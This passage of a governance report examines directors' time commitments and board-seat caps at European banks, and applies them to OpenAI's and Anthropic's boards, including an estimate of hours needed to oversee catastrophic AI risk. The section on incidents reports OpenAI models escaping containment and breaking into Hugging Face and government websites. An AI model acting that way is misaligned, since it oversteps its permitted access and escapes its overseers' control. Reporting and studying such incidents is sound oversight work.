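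Directors' other work seems to have grown even more than their bank work. Their total rose by 22.5 days between the two reports, and less than six of those days were for the bank. The new total of 195.5 days is close to a full working year of about 220, and since it is an average, many directors must exceed it. These directors have less time to spare in a crisis than the increase in bank days suggests.

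They also hold many seats despite the limit. In the later sample, 4.2% of outside directors held 11 to 15 seats and another 1.3% held more than 15. Seats within a group or at charities can make this lawful, and the limit may not apply to some of the smaller banks in the sample because they aren't significant enough.

Article 91 lets a person who gives up an executive seat take two more non-executive ones, which only roughly reflects the time each role takes. At the declared average of 28 days each, two non-executive seats take 56 days a year, and even at the largest banks they would take about 105, while a full-time executive job takes roughly 220. So a serving executive at the limit usually has far less free time than an outside director with four seats, even though both comply.

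#### Whether directors really work more

The rise from 22 days to 28 may partly reflect a change in how candidates fill in the form. When the ECB (2019) published its first average, it said that the exercise would not lead to a definition of sufficient time, but the figure showed later candidates what a normal answer looked like. Someone who had planned to write 18 days would have a good reason to write 25, whether or not they intended to work any longer.

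The samples also differ. The first covered 586 appointments at 256 banks and other entities, and the second covered 4,200 appointments at 692. Some of the increase is probably real, since surveys of ordinary companies also show directors' hours going up. The ECB acknowledges that the declarations may not reflect the time directors actually spend.

The ECB sees further evidence of improvement in its own decisions, but the two figures it gives measure different things. In 2018, it attached conditions, obligations or recommendations about time to its decisions on around one in five of the outside directors it assessed. In 2024, less than 10% of all the conditions and similar provisions it imposed concerned time. Because the second figure is a share of provisions rather than directors, it could fall if the ECB imposed more provisions about other subjects, even if just as many directors were short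 of time.

### The Walker Review

Britain considered a minimum number of days for bank directors a decade before the ECB published its first averages. After the financial crisis, the government asked Sir David Walker, a banker and former Bank of England director, to review how banks were run. He published his final recommendations in November 2009 as *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry*.

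Walker wanted outside directors to have enough time "to assess risk and ask tough questions about strategy" (quoted in Macknight, 2010, *Walker Review Recommends Bank Board Overhaul to Monitor Bonuses*). He thought boardrooms had not been challenging enough. He said directors had to be able to stop powerful chief executives from leading their banks to ruin (Moore, 2009, *Walker warns banks*).

He first proposed, in July 2009, that every outside director of a bank or similar institution should give at least 30 to 36 days a year. The law firm Mayer Brown reports that many people criticised this as too prescriptive. Others complained that it ignored the differences between a major bank, a life insurer and a fund manager, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Review of Corporate Governance in UK Banks and other Financial Industry* (2009). A director of a global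 bank may well need more than 30 days, and a director of a small fund manager fewer.

Banks and investors also lobbied against the proposal, and Walker softened it. Tax Research UK's *Walker tempers view on non-executives* (2009) reproduces his remark to the Financial Times that he had never intended to exclude chief executives of other companies from bank boards, and responds that he should have intended to.

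According to City A.M.'s *Walker Review*, the final version called for several outside directors at each of the largest listed banks and life insurers to give a minimum of 30 to 36 days, a commitment to be written into their letters of appointment. The pay consultancy Guerdon Associates (2009) says the minimum applied to outside directors generally, but City A.M.'s version fits better with Walker's decision to soften the proposal. Guerdon also reports that Walker expected the chair of a major bank to spend about two thirds of their time on the job.

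The compromise has some merit, because a board can keep one or two serving chief executives, who know what it is like to run a large company, as long as enough other directors have time to study the risks. But it also brings back the free-riding problem, because the chief executives may come to rely on what those directors tell them.

Walker's range of 30 to 36 days now looks modest for the largest banks. Bank directors in the euro area declare an average of 28 days, but those at banks with more than €100 billion in assets declare almost 53. Neither figure shows how many days would have been enough in 2007. A director could have spent 36 days on a bank's papers without learning how much its mortgage securities might lose, if the managers who wrote the papers didn't know either.

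### General caps in four countries

Some countries also limit board seats outside banking. Germany's Stock Corporation Act limits seats on supervisory boards, which oversee the separate management boards that run companies. India has a broad limit in its Companies Act 2013 and a tighter one in its securities regulator's listing rules. Hong Kong's stock exchange introduced a cap for independent directors in July 2025. China's securities regulator cut its limit for independent directors from five seats to three in its 2023 *Measures for the Administration of Independent Directors of Listed Companies*.

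| Place | Whom the cap covers | Most seats allowed | How it counts seats | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Supervisory board members | 10 | Chairs count double, and up to five group seats don't count for heads of the parent company | None |
| India, Companies Act | All directors | 20, of which at most 10 at public companies | Includes seats as a substitute for another director | None |
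| India, listing rules | Directors of listed companies | 7, or 3 independent seats for a full-time director of a listed company | Listed companies only | None |
| Hong Kong | Independent directors | 6 | Companies listed in Hong Kong, with a transition until annual meetings from July 2028 | None |
| China | Independent directors | 3, in principle | Companies listed in mainland China | 15 days a year on site |

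These caps vary too widely to all reflect the same view of how much one person can do. At 35 days a seat, the lower end of Deloitte's British estimate, ten seats would take 350 days a year. A German supervisory board seat may take less time than a British one, but a person with ten of them would still be extremely busy, so the German cap excludes only extreme cases. The Chinese cap is much closer to the three seats at which most researchers start to call a director busy.

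Some of these rules address gaps in ISS's limits. German law counts a chair role twice, which reflects the chair's heavier workload. India's listing rules are stricter for all full-time directors of listed companies, not only chief executives. Hong Kong's cap, however, covers independent directors but not executives or representatives of large shareholders, who may be just as short of time.

China is the only one of the four with a minimum time requirement. A director with three seats must spend at least 45 days a year on site, which is a modest burden for a retired person but a large one for a professor with a full teaching load. A company can check attendance more easily than it can check how long a director reads at home. But because the rule counts only days on site, a director can comply by spending 15 days in meetings without ever opening the papers, and 40 days studying the accounts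 at home would not make up for visiting on only ten.

### What happens when a cap takes effect

There appears to be little direct evidence on whether companies do better after a cap on board seats is introduced. Most research on busy directors compares companies under rules that stay the same, or follows directors whose workload changes for some other reason. The ECB's figures don't allow a before-and-after comparison, because Article 91 was in force before the first exercise.

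Caps are also hard to study. Article 91 arrived with many other banking reforms, so a simple comparison of banks before and after 2014 would mix their effects. Long transitions add to the difficulty. Directors in Hong Kong have three years to give up seats and can choose which ones, so a company that loses a director in 2027 may be one the director already wanted to leave.

A better test would compare companies in the same country whose directors are just over a new cap, and must give up a seat elsewhere, with companies whose directors are just within it. China's cut from five seats to three suits this design, because directors with four or five seats had to change and directors with three did not. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the cap from the effects of other changes in the 2023 rules, including the required days on site.

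Until someone does this well, the merger studies are the closest substitute. Hauser found that companies gained when their directors lost a seat elsewhere, which suggests that a cap would help the companies where directors stay. But a merger abolishes the other board, whereas under a cap that board remains and has to replace the director. The merger studies don't measure the effect on that board's company, which could be a loss if the replacement is much less able.

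### Arguments against caps

The most common worry about board-seat limits is a shortage of experienced directors. Suppose that 300 bank boards each need someone who understands complex derivatives, and only 60 people qualify. Each of them would have to sit on five boards to meet the need. A cap of three would leave 120 boards without a qualified director. The same could happen with any scarce skill, including knowledge of AI.

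How much harm a cap does depends on why the skill is scarce. If boards keep recruiting the same 60 people because they already know them, a cap may push boards to look further and find that many others qualify. If only 60 people qualify, the cap does harm at first, though it may also lead companies to train more. Exceptions, such as the extra seat that supervisors may authorise under Article 91, can limit the damage, but too many would make the cap meaningless.

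Most caps also don't count full-time jobs, and ISS's limits largely don't either. A time rule accounts for those jobs better in principle, but it encourages directors to report whatever number the authorities want. The ECB's process has the same weakness, and a fixed legal minimum would make it worse because every director would know what number to report.

A supervisor can check some time declarations against facts. Two banks can compare what the same director told each of them, and a declared total of 400 days of work a year is impossible. Attendance records and the questions a director asks are harder to fake than a total on a form. A minimum time requirement is therefore most useful as a reason to check a director's diary, and much less useful as evidence that the director did the work.

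### The United States and AI legislation

American law has no general cap on board seats. Delaware's corporation law sets neither a maximum number of seats nor a minimum number of hours. The Clayton Act, a federal competition law, bars a person from being a director of two large competing companies to keep the companies from coordinating, but the same person could legally sit on twenty boards of companies that don't compete. The New York Stock Exchange comes closer to regulating directors' time. If a member of a listed company's audit committee also serves on the audit committees of more than two other public companies, the board must decide whether that person can still do the job, and disclose its decision.

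The main AI laws don't fill this gap. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance practices, but it doesn't cap directors' board seats or specify how much time they should spend on those risks. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models but has no equivalent of Article 91.

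An outside director of a significant European bank who joined the board of a commercial AI developer would therefore have to count the new seat towards the limit of four and tell the bank how many days it would take. The AI developer would have no such duty to ask about the director's seat at the bank.

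## What else the directors of frontier AI developers do

No law requires an AI developer to add up its directors' other work, but company announcements, a prospectus and press reports allow a partial count. OpenAI and Anthropic have fifteen outside directors between them, and at least six are chief executives of another company or investment firm. Five of those six would be within the limits that ISS and European bank supervisors use.

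These two developers are the clearest cases because AI is nearly all of their business. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI infrastructure chief Katti to leave role and become adviser*, and also launches rockets. A director of one of those companies could work 300 hours a year and spend very few of them on AI, so the director's outside commitments would be an even poorer guide to how much time they have for catastrophic risk.

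### Who sits on the two companies' boards

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group, the company that develops and sells the models. The Foundation controls the company and appoints all of its directors. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Our structure* lists seven outside directors of the Foundation and the chief executive, Sam Altman. All of them except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, also sit on the company's board.

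In July the OpenAI Foundation announced that two serving chief executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, followed them onto the Foundation's board in September. According to the Foundation, he is a non-voting observer at the company, as Kolter is, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards.

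Anthropic has one board with seven directors. The two insiders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Daniela also chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints a majority of the directors.

Most of the occupations in the table come from The Information's organisation chart for OpenAI (July 2026 version) and Palazzolo's organisation chart, *Anthropic* (last updated in May 2026). If an entry is followed by a year, the director may have left that role since then. A dash means that no other role is recorded, though the director may have one.

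| Director | Board | Main occupation | Other boards and public roles | Safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | OpenAI, both (chair) | Co-founder of Sierra, an AI start-up | – | Founding chair, 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | OpenAI, both | Chief executive of Quora | – | Yes, 2024 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | OpenAI, both | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Pfizer and a presidential advisory council, 2024 | – |
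| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI, both | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | – | Yes, 2025 |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | OpenAI, both | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | BlackRock, Topgolf Callaway, Kosmos Energy and Terminal Investment, when appointed | – |
| Nicole Seligman | OpenAI, both | Former general counsel of Sony | – | Yes, 2024 |
| David Vélez | OpenAI, both | Chairman and chief executive of Nubank | Leads a family philanthropy | – |
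| Robin Vince | OpenAI, both | Chairman and chief executive of BNY | A hospital, an arts centre and five business or advisory bodies | – |
| Zico Kolter | OpenAI Foundation | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer on the company's board | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation | Senior adviser at a US government AI centre | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; observer on the company's board | Yes |
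| Yasmin Razavi | Anthropic | Investor at Spark Capital | – | – |
| Jay Kreps | Anthropic | Chief executive of Confluent, a data company | – | – |
| Reed Hastings | Anthropic (lead independent director) | Co-founder of Netflix | Netflix (chair), Bloomberg and the KIPP charter schools, 2025 | – |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic | Former White House official | – | Yes |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | – | Yes |

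The older entries may be out of date. OpenAI listed Ogunlesi's four other boards when it appointed him, and its announcement of Desmond-Hellmann's appointment is from 2024. Hastings chaired Netflix and sat on Bloomberg's board in May 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025). Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) also lists his seat at KIPP, a network of 275 schools. Later reports call him only Netflix's co-founder, so he may no longer be its chair.

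OpenAI's safety committee started in May 2024 with Taylor as chair and Altman as a member, according to OpenAI (2024). By September 2024, neither was on it. The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* lists Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. If those four are still on the committee, it has five members, including Christiano.

Anthropic's safety and risk committee had only two members in October 2026, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Under the British code, the audit committee of a larger listed company should have three independent directors. One advantage of a two-person committee is that neither member can easily assume the other has read the papers. But a bad quarter or a takeover bid at Novartis would distract Narasimhan, and he is half of the committee.

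### What Anthropic had to disclose when it listed

Much of this information about Anthropic is public because the company sold shares. It published its prospectus in October 2026, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

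OpenAI filed preliminary listing papers confidentially with the regulator in June, so they were not made public. In September Altman said the company would not list in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Until it lists, outsiders have to rely mainly on what OpenAI chooses to announce about its directors.

American securities rules require a prospectus to describe each director's jobs over the previous five years and any seats on public company boards. It doesn't have to give the hours each role takes or mention a director's charity work. Anthropic's first annual proxy statement, the document a listed company sends shareholders before they vote, should be more useful. It has to give the number of board meetings and name any director who attended less than 75% of board and committee meetings.

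The proxy rules also require meeting counts for the audit, pay and nominating committees, but not for a safety committee. Anthropic could therefore comply in full without revealing how many times Narasimhan and Liddell met in a year. Publishing that count would burden the company very little. The count would still be a crude measure, since a short meeting counts as much as a long one.

The filing also disclosed that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, one of its managers, on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL. Nasdaq allows this because the trust controls a majority of board seats, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" that doesn't need an independent nominating committee. A manager has less reason than an outsider to insist on directors with plenty of time to check managers. The trust's power to appoint the majority of directors limits this problem, provided that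 the trustees themselves ask candidates about their time.

### Zico Kolter

Kolter was a professor and head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon when he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), his research covers AI safety and automated ways of testing a model's robustness. This background should cut his learning time considerably. When managers present test results, he can ask how they ran the tests and what the tests would miss. A director from banking might need weeks of study to think of those questions.

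Kolter's university job also keeps that knowledge current, which matters in a field where last year's methods may already be out of date. A retired expert with three free days a week might fall behind within a couple of years. So the hours Kolter spends on research leave him less time for OpenAI, but they also benefit the company.

Kolter's work for OpenAI includes sitting on the Foundation's board and chairing its safety committee. He may also attend every meeting of the company's board under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Fortune (2025) reports that the agreement gives him "full observation rights" and access to the information that the company's board receives about AI safety decisions. The agreement names no one besides Kolter and Bonta.

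Keeping the head of safety off the company's board separates him from some of the commercial decisions. It probably saves him little time, because an observer who wants to follow the discussion has to read the same papers as a director.

American universities commonly let professors spend about one day a week on outside work. Chairing an ordinary committee would use all or nearly all of that time, since Deloitte puts the workload at 45 to 50 days a year. Chairing one that reviews the release of frontier models may well take more. Releases and incidents can also happen in the middle of term, when professors are teaching.

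How Kolter manages this is not public. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, he had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent security incidents. His public silence is weak evidence about his workload, since a chair can spend weeks on an investigation without talking to the press.

### Paul Christiano

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing frontier models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's models have changed greatly since he left, but he has spent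 much of that time studying such models from outside the company.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He described these figures as rough statements of belief, not the output of a model. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

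In the earlier model of how directors divide their hours, directors give more time to the boards they care more about. Christiano has given about as strong a reason to care as any director could, but the time he gives also depends on how many hours he has available, which he has not disclosed.

Christiano still has his government role. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a senior adviser at CAISI, and Raj also calls him an adviser to the US government in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, although Axios used the past tense. Neither the Foundation nor Christiano has said how much of his week the role takes. He would have only evenings and holidays for OpenAI if the post is full-time, but more time than almost any other director in the table if it takes a few days a month.

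At CAISI he recuses himself from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. This is sensible, because a director of OpenAI shouldn't be judging its competitors for the government either, and it might free some of his time. But the government can no longer use him on the evaluations he knows best, and very few people have his combination of skills.

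He and Kolter might also make it easier for the other directors to do less. If the others come to treat the two specialists' approval as sufficient, the oversight expected of eleven people may come from only two, who also have other jobs.

### The boards against existing limits

Based on the recorded seats, every director is within ISS's limits of five seats, or three for a public company's chief executive. The table adds a second test that treats each developer as if it were a significant European bank under Article 91. It assumes that directors still hold the older seats listed above.

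| Director | Seats ISS counts | ISS limit | European bank limit | Full-time job elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogunlesi | 3 | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Vince | 1 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Vélez | 1 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| D'Angelo | 0 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Narasimhan | At most 2 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Kreps | At most 2 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Hastings | 2 | Pass | Pass | None recorded |
| Kolter | 0 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
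| Christiano | 0 | Pass | Pass | Unclear |

Ogunlesi is the only one of these directors who clearly exceeds the European limit. He holds five non-executive seats, at BlackRock, Topgolf Callaway, Kosmos, Terminal Investment and OpenAI, which is one too many even before counting his main job. That job is at Global Infrastructure Partners, which BlackRock owns, so his seats at the two would probably count together as one executive seat. He would then have four other non-executive seats, where the rules allow two. A supervisor could authorise a third but not a fourth. At the survey averages, his five seats would take about 1,000 hours a year on top of his main job, though his work for BlackRock's board presumably overlaps with it.

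He would pass ISS's test, because ISS counts only his seats at BlackRock, Topgolf Callaway and Kosmos. If OpenAI lists its shares, his total will rise to four and he will still pass. He may have given up some of these seats since he joined OpenAI, in which case he might pass the European test too.

Vince better illustrates what the limits leave out. The OpenAI Foundation lists eight roles besides his two at OpenAI: running BNY, sitting on the boards of a hospital and an arts centre, and belonging to four American business groups and an advisory board of Singapore's central bank. ISS counts one of these ten roles. The European rule would count two, BNY and OpenAI, because it ignores charities and treats OpenAI's two boards as one group at most. Some of his memberships may take only a day or two a year, but running BNY is a full-time job.

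Outside directors of the largest euro-area banks declare a time commitment of almost 53 days a year to the role. To match that, Vince would have to give OpenAI one day a week. Vélez would have to do the same while Nubank, which has more than 135 million customers, prepares to open a bank in the United States. Either man could conceivably manage it, but it seems a lot to expect.

Razavi isn't in the second table because too little is on record about her other roles. If, like many venture investors, she sits on the boards of several young companies, she could easily pass the ISS test but fail the European one badly.

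When Anthropic listed in November, the ISS total for each of its directors rose by one. Kolter and Christiano, two of the people with the most direct responsibility for OpenAI's safety, would stay at zero even if OpenAI listed, because they are only observers on its board. Their ISS totals would therefore leave out their commitments to OpenAI.

Investors could do little about a director who failed. At Anthropic, the trust elects a majority of the board, and an entity controlled by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes for the remaining seats. A busy director could therefore stay on even if every other shareholder voted against them. At OpenAI, the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In practice, Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's directors themselves have to hold directors accountable.

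Declarations of time like those European bank supervisors collect would be much more informative about these two boards than either limit. The companies' announcements give directors' job titles and credentials, which anyone can check, but not their hours. Readers can identify the directors who probably have little time to spare, but can't tell whether a busy director such as Vince still reads every safety report, or whether a retired director reads any.

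### Expertise, shortage of time and conflicts of interest

Several of the busiest directors bring knowledge that an AI developer needs. Vince used to be chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. Narasimhan runs a drug company, which has to decide from incomplete trial results whether a product is safe enough to sell. AI developers mostly lack the agreed methods and strict regulator that drug companies have for this, but his experience should still help him question a confident safety report. Nakasone, who has no full-time job in the record, used to lead the US military's Cyber Command, which is relevant because OpenAI's agents have recently broken into outside computer systems.

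Serving executives who join a board for their expertise may have to do both jobs in the same week. If criminals used an AI model to attack the banking system, OpenAI would urgently want the judgement of Vince and Vélez, but both men would be at their own banks, where their first duty lies. A pandemic that an AI system helped to cause would put Narasimhan in a similar position. Seat counts and annual averages don't show these clashes, which would come when the safety committees had the most to do.

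A director with enough time for the job can still have a conflict of interest. Razavi's firm invests in Anthropic, which gives her a good reason to study the company closely, but also a financial reason to resist an expensive delay to a new model. Giving up her other boards would not remove that financial reason.

The insiders have even more money at stake. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR, and employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute about whether to delay a model. Dissolving the trust would be difficult, since all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders would have to agree. If they did, the trust could no longer appoint directors, however many hours its appointees had worked.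 Dario Amodei said at the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and would not bend to business pressure.

Conflicts of interest and lack of time also need different remedies. Recusal deals with Christiano's conflict at CAISI, but it doesn't show whether he has enough time for OpenAI. In 2023 he was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Such past service might raise questions about loyalty or confidential information, but it takes no time from OpenAI now. A director with too little time can't fix that by declaring interests, and has to give up a role, get more help or leave the board.

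## How many hours overseeing catastrophic AI risk would take

The time a director needs depends first on what the board has to decide. OpenAI is the best starting point because the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated the powers of its Safety and Security Committee in 2025 and made the main terms public.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can decide

The committee has gained power in stages. At the end of 2023, before it existed, Sam Altman and his team decided whether to release a model, and the board could overrule them, according to Firstpost's *Who’s the boss?* (2023). OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee. Executives would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and together with the full board it could delay a release until the company had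 dealt with its concerns.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and the two attorneys general set conditions for not objecting. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions. The committee stays with the nonprofit and reviews how OpenAI and the companies it controls develop and deploy models. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds for release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

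The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) goes a little further by giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, with the details left to a separate contract. This probably adds to the workload, because a committee whose approval the company needs has to take a view on each model, while one that can only object may stay silent about a model it hasn't studied.

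The power to overrule the thresholds takes time to use well. Checking that managers have put a model in the right risk category might take an hour. To conclude that a model is too dangerous even though it passed the tests, directors have to understand the tests well enough to explain what the tests missed.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop training. Both agreements cover model development, so it could plausibly demand a pause, but the only halting power they describe is over releases. Several of OpenAI's most important safety decisions in 2026 were about training.

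The committee's work also covers much more than catastrophes. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in an interview published by Fortune that it covers the whole range of safety and security problems in widely used AI systems. A chatbot that damages people's mental health is one example. Work on such problems is worthwhile, but it leaves less time for catastrophic risk. Neither agreement sets a minimum number of meetings or hours.

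### A year of releases, incidents and pauses

When OpenAI releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Between late June and mid-November 2026 it published at least seven system cards and updates:

- OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), on 26 June
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July
- a further safety document from OpenAI on an updated GPT-5.6, in August
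- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October
- OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 26 October
- OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November

Some of these cover small changes to existing models, but GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 look like the major releases. OpenAI had already released the first model it treated as having High cyber capability in February, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seem to have followed in the spring. That makes about six major releases in the twelve months to November 2026.

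The GPT-5.6 card has 80 numbered pages and about 144,000 characters. The web version of the Astra card had about 248,000 characters on 20 October, including appendices that OpenAI added after the release. It would fill about 138 pages at the same number of characters per page. The two cards average 109 pages. These page counts are only a guide to what directors have to read, because directors may receive shorter papers than these public documents, or longer ones with confidential results.

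Incidents add to directors' workload. In July two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. An AFP report in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn* also lists unauthorised access to websites run by US federal agencies and to an Australian government portal for health statistics.

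OpenAI slowed or stopped work several times because of these incidents and its own test results. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some frontier training after the Hugging Face break-in, while engineers improved model isolation and monitoring. The company held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August. In late September it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and, according to Israel National News, temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models.

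Some decisions also come before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards for a model as capable as Astra even when only employees use it. The Astra card describes alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, and then a period of restricted access. If the committee considers internal use separately from release, one model may require two decisions.

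### Who made the decisions in 2026

OpenAI usually describes these decisions with the word "we". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Critical is the framework's highest risk level. OpenAI based this conclusion on evaluations from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay the release.

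On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough to release it anyway. *Path to Astra* explains the reasoning at some length without mentioning the board or the committee. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, publicly explained why. OpenAI limited the June preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

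The committee's role in an earlier release is better documented. According to Quartz, the committee reviewed the safety evaluations of o1-preview, a reasoning model, before OpenAI launched it in 2024. It also spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety measures and made recommendations in five areas, which OpenAI said it would implement.

The committee may still have been active in 2026. If the approval right works as the California memorandum describes, the committee presumably agreed to Astra's release, and an announcement written for customers might well leave that out. But the public record doesn't show whether the committee questioned executives for weeks or approved their plan in twenty minutes. An estimate of hours therefore has to start from what the committee's powers would require it to do.

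### Three estimates

The estimate below has a low, middle and high case for two kinds of director. The ordinary director relies on the committee but still follows the main safety questions. The committee member studies each release and helps respond to incidents. Every case includes 242 hours of routine company work, the average that directors of American public companies report. The estimate uses the public company average because OpenAI, though unlisted, is far larger than most private companies.

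For each director, the total is

T = 242 + R × (p/s + d) + B × b + N × c + e,

where R is the number of major releases a year, p the pages the director reads for each, s the pages read per hour and d the hours spent deciding on each release. B is the number of safety briefings and b the hours each one takes. N is the number of serious incidents, c the hours per incident, and e the hours a year with staff and outside evaluators.

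| Assumption | Ordinary director: low, middle, high | Committee member: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Major releases a year (R) | 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8 |
| Pages read per release (p) | 15, 40, 110 | 45, 110, 220 |
| Pages read per hour (s) | 30, 20, 10 | 30, 20, 10 |
| Hours deciding on each release (d) | 1, 3, 6 | 4, 12, 24 |
| Safety briefings a year (B) | 8, 8, 12 | 5, 12, 24 |
| Hours per briefing (b) | 0.5, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 5 |
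| Serious incidents a year (N) | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Hours per incident (c) | 3, 8, 20 | 10, 25, 60 |
| Hours a year with staff and outside evaluators (e) | 0, 6, 24 | 6, 36, 96 |

Some of these numbers are based on evidence. The six releases match the count for 2026, and 110 pages is roughly the average length of the two measured system cards. The 220 pages in the high case allow for reports by outside evaluators and internal papers. The fastest reading speed, 30 pages an hour, comes from Board Intelligence, and the slower speeds allow for dense technical tables. The five briefings match the number of times an average board committee meets. The four incidents are the three that AFP listed, plus one in case OpenAI dealt with another without publicizing it.

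The remaining numbers are guesses. For a committee member, 12 hours on a release would allow two three-hour meetings and six hours of calls and follow-up questions. This doesn't seem excessive, given that four outside firms spent more than a month looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards. The 25 hours for an incident consist of a two-hour emergency meeting, five one-hour updates, eight hours on the investigation's findings and ten on deciding which work can resume. In the high case, an incident takes 20 hours a week for three weeks.

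For a committee member in the middle case, the arithmetic is

242 + 6 × (110/20 + 12) + 12 × 5 + 4 × 25 + 36 = 543 hours.

| Hours a year | Ordinary, low | Ordinary, middle | Ordinary, high | Committee, low | Committee, middle | Committee, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine company work | 242 | 242 | 242 | 242 | 242 | 242 |
| Reading | 2 | 12 | 88 | 6 | 33 | 176 |
| Briefings | 4 | 8 | 24 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
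| Release decisions | 4 | 18 | 48 | 16 | 72 | 192 |
| Incidents | 6 | 32 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 360 |
| Staff and outside evaluators | 0 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 36 | 96 |
| **Total** | **258** | **318** | **546** | **310** | **543** | **1,186** |
| Compared with 242 hours | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |

An ordinary director could probably manage the middle case, which adds about an hour and a half a week to a normal board seat. A committee member would need 543 hours a year, more than twice the usual time. That is 68 eight-hour days, compared with the roughly 53 days that outside directors declare at the largest euro-area banks. It seems reasonable that a frontier developer's safety committee would need somewhat more time than a big bank's board, so the middle estimate is not absurd. The high estimate of 1,186 hours is more than half of a full-time job.

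#### What could make the totals wrong

The totals may count some work twice, because the 242 hours already include some risk oversight and the occasional crisis. A safety committee member might also be excused from another committee, which could save about 45 hours. But OpenAI may not have much room to excuse people, because the California memorandum requires the company's board to have three other committees, for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, made up entirely of independent directors.

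Other omissions, such as the smaller releases and the time a new director needs to learn the subject, make the totals too low. If that learning took 100 hours, the middle case for a committee member would rise to 643 hours in the first year. Directors who sit on both OpenAI boards must also take annual training on their duties to each, and members of another of the nonprofit's committees must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year. Kolter, who may also attend the company's board and committee meetings, could easily need more time than anyone else.

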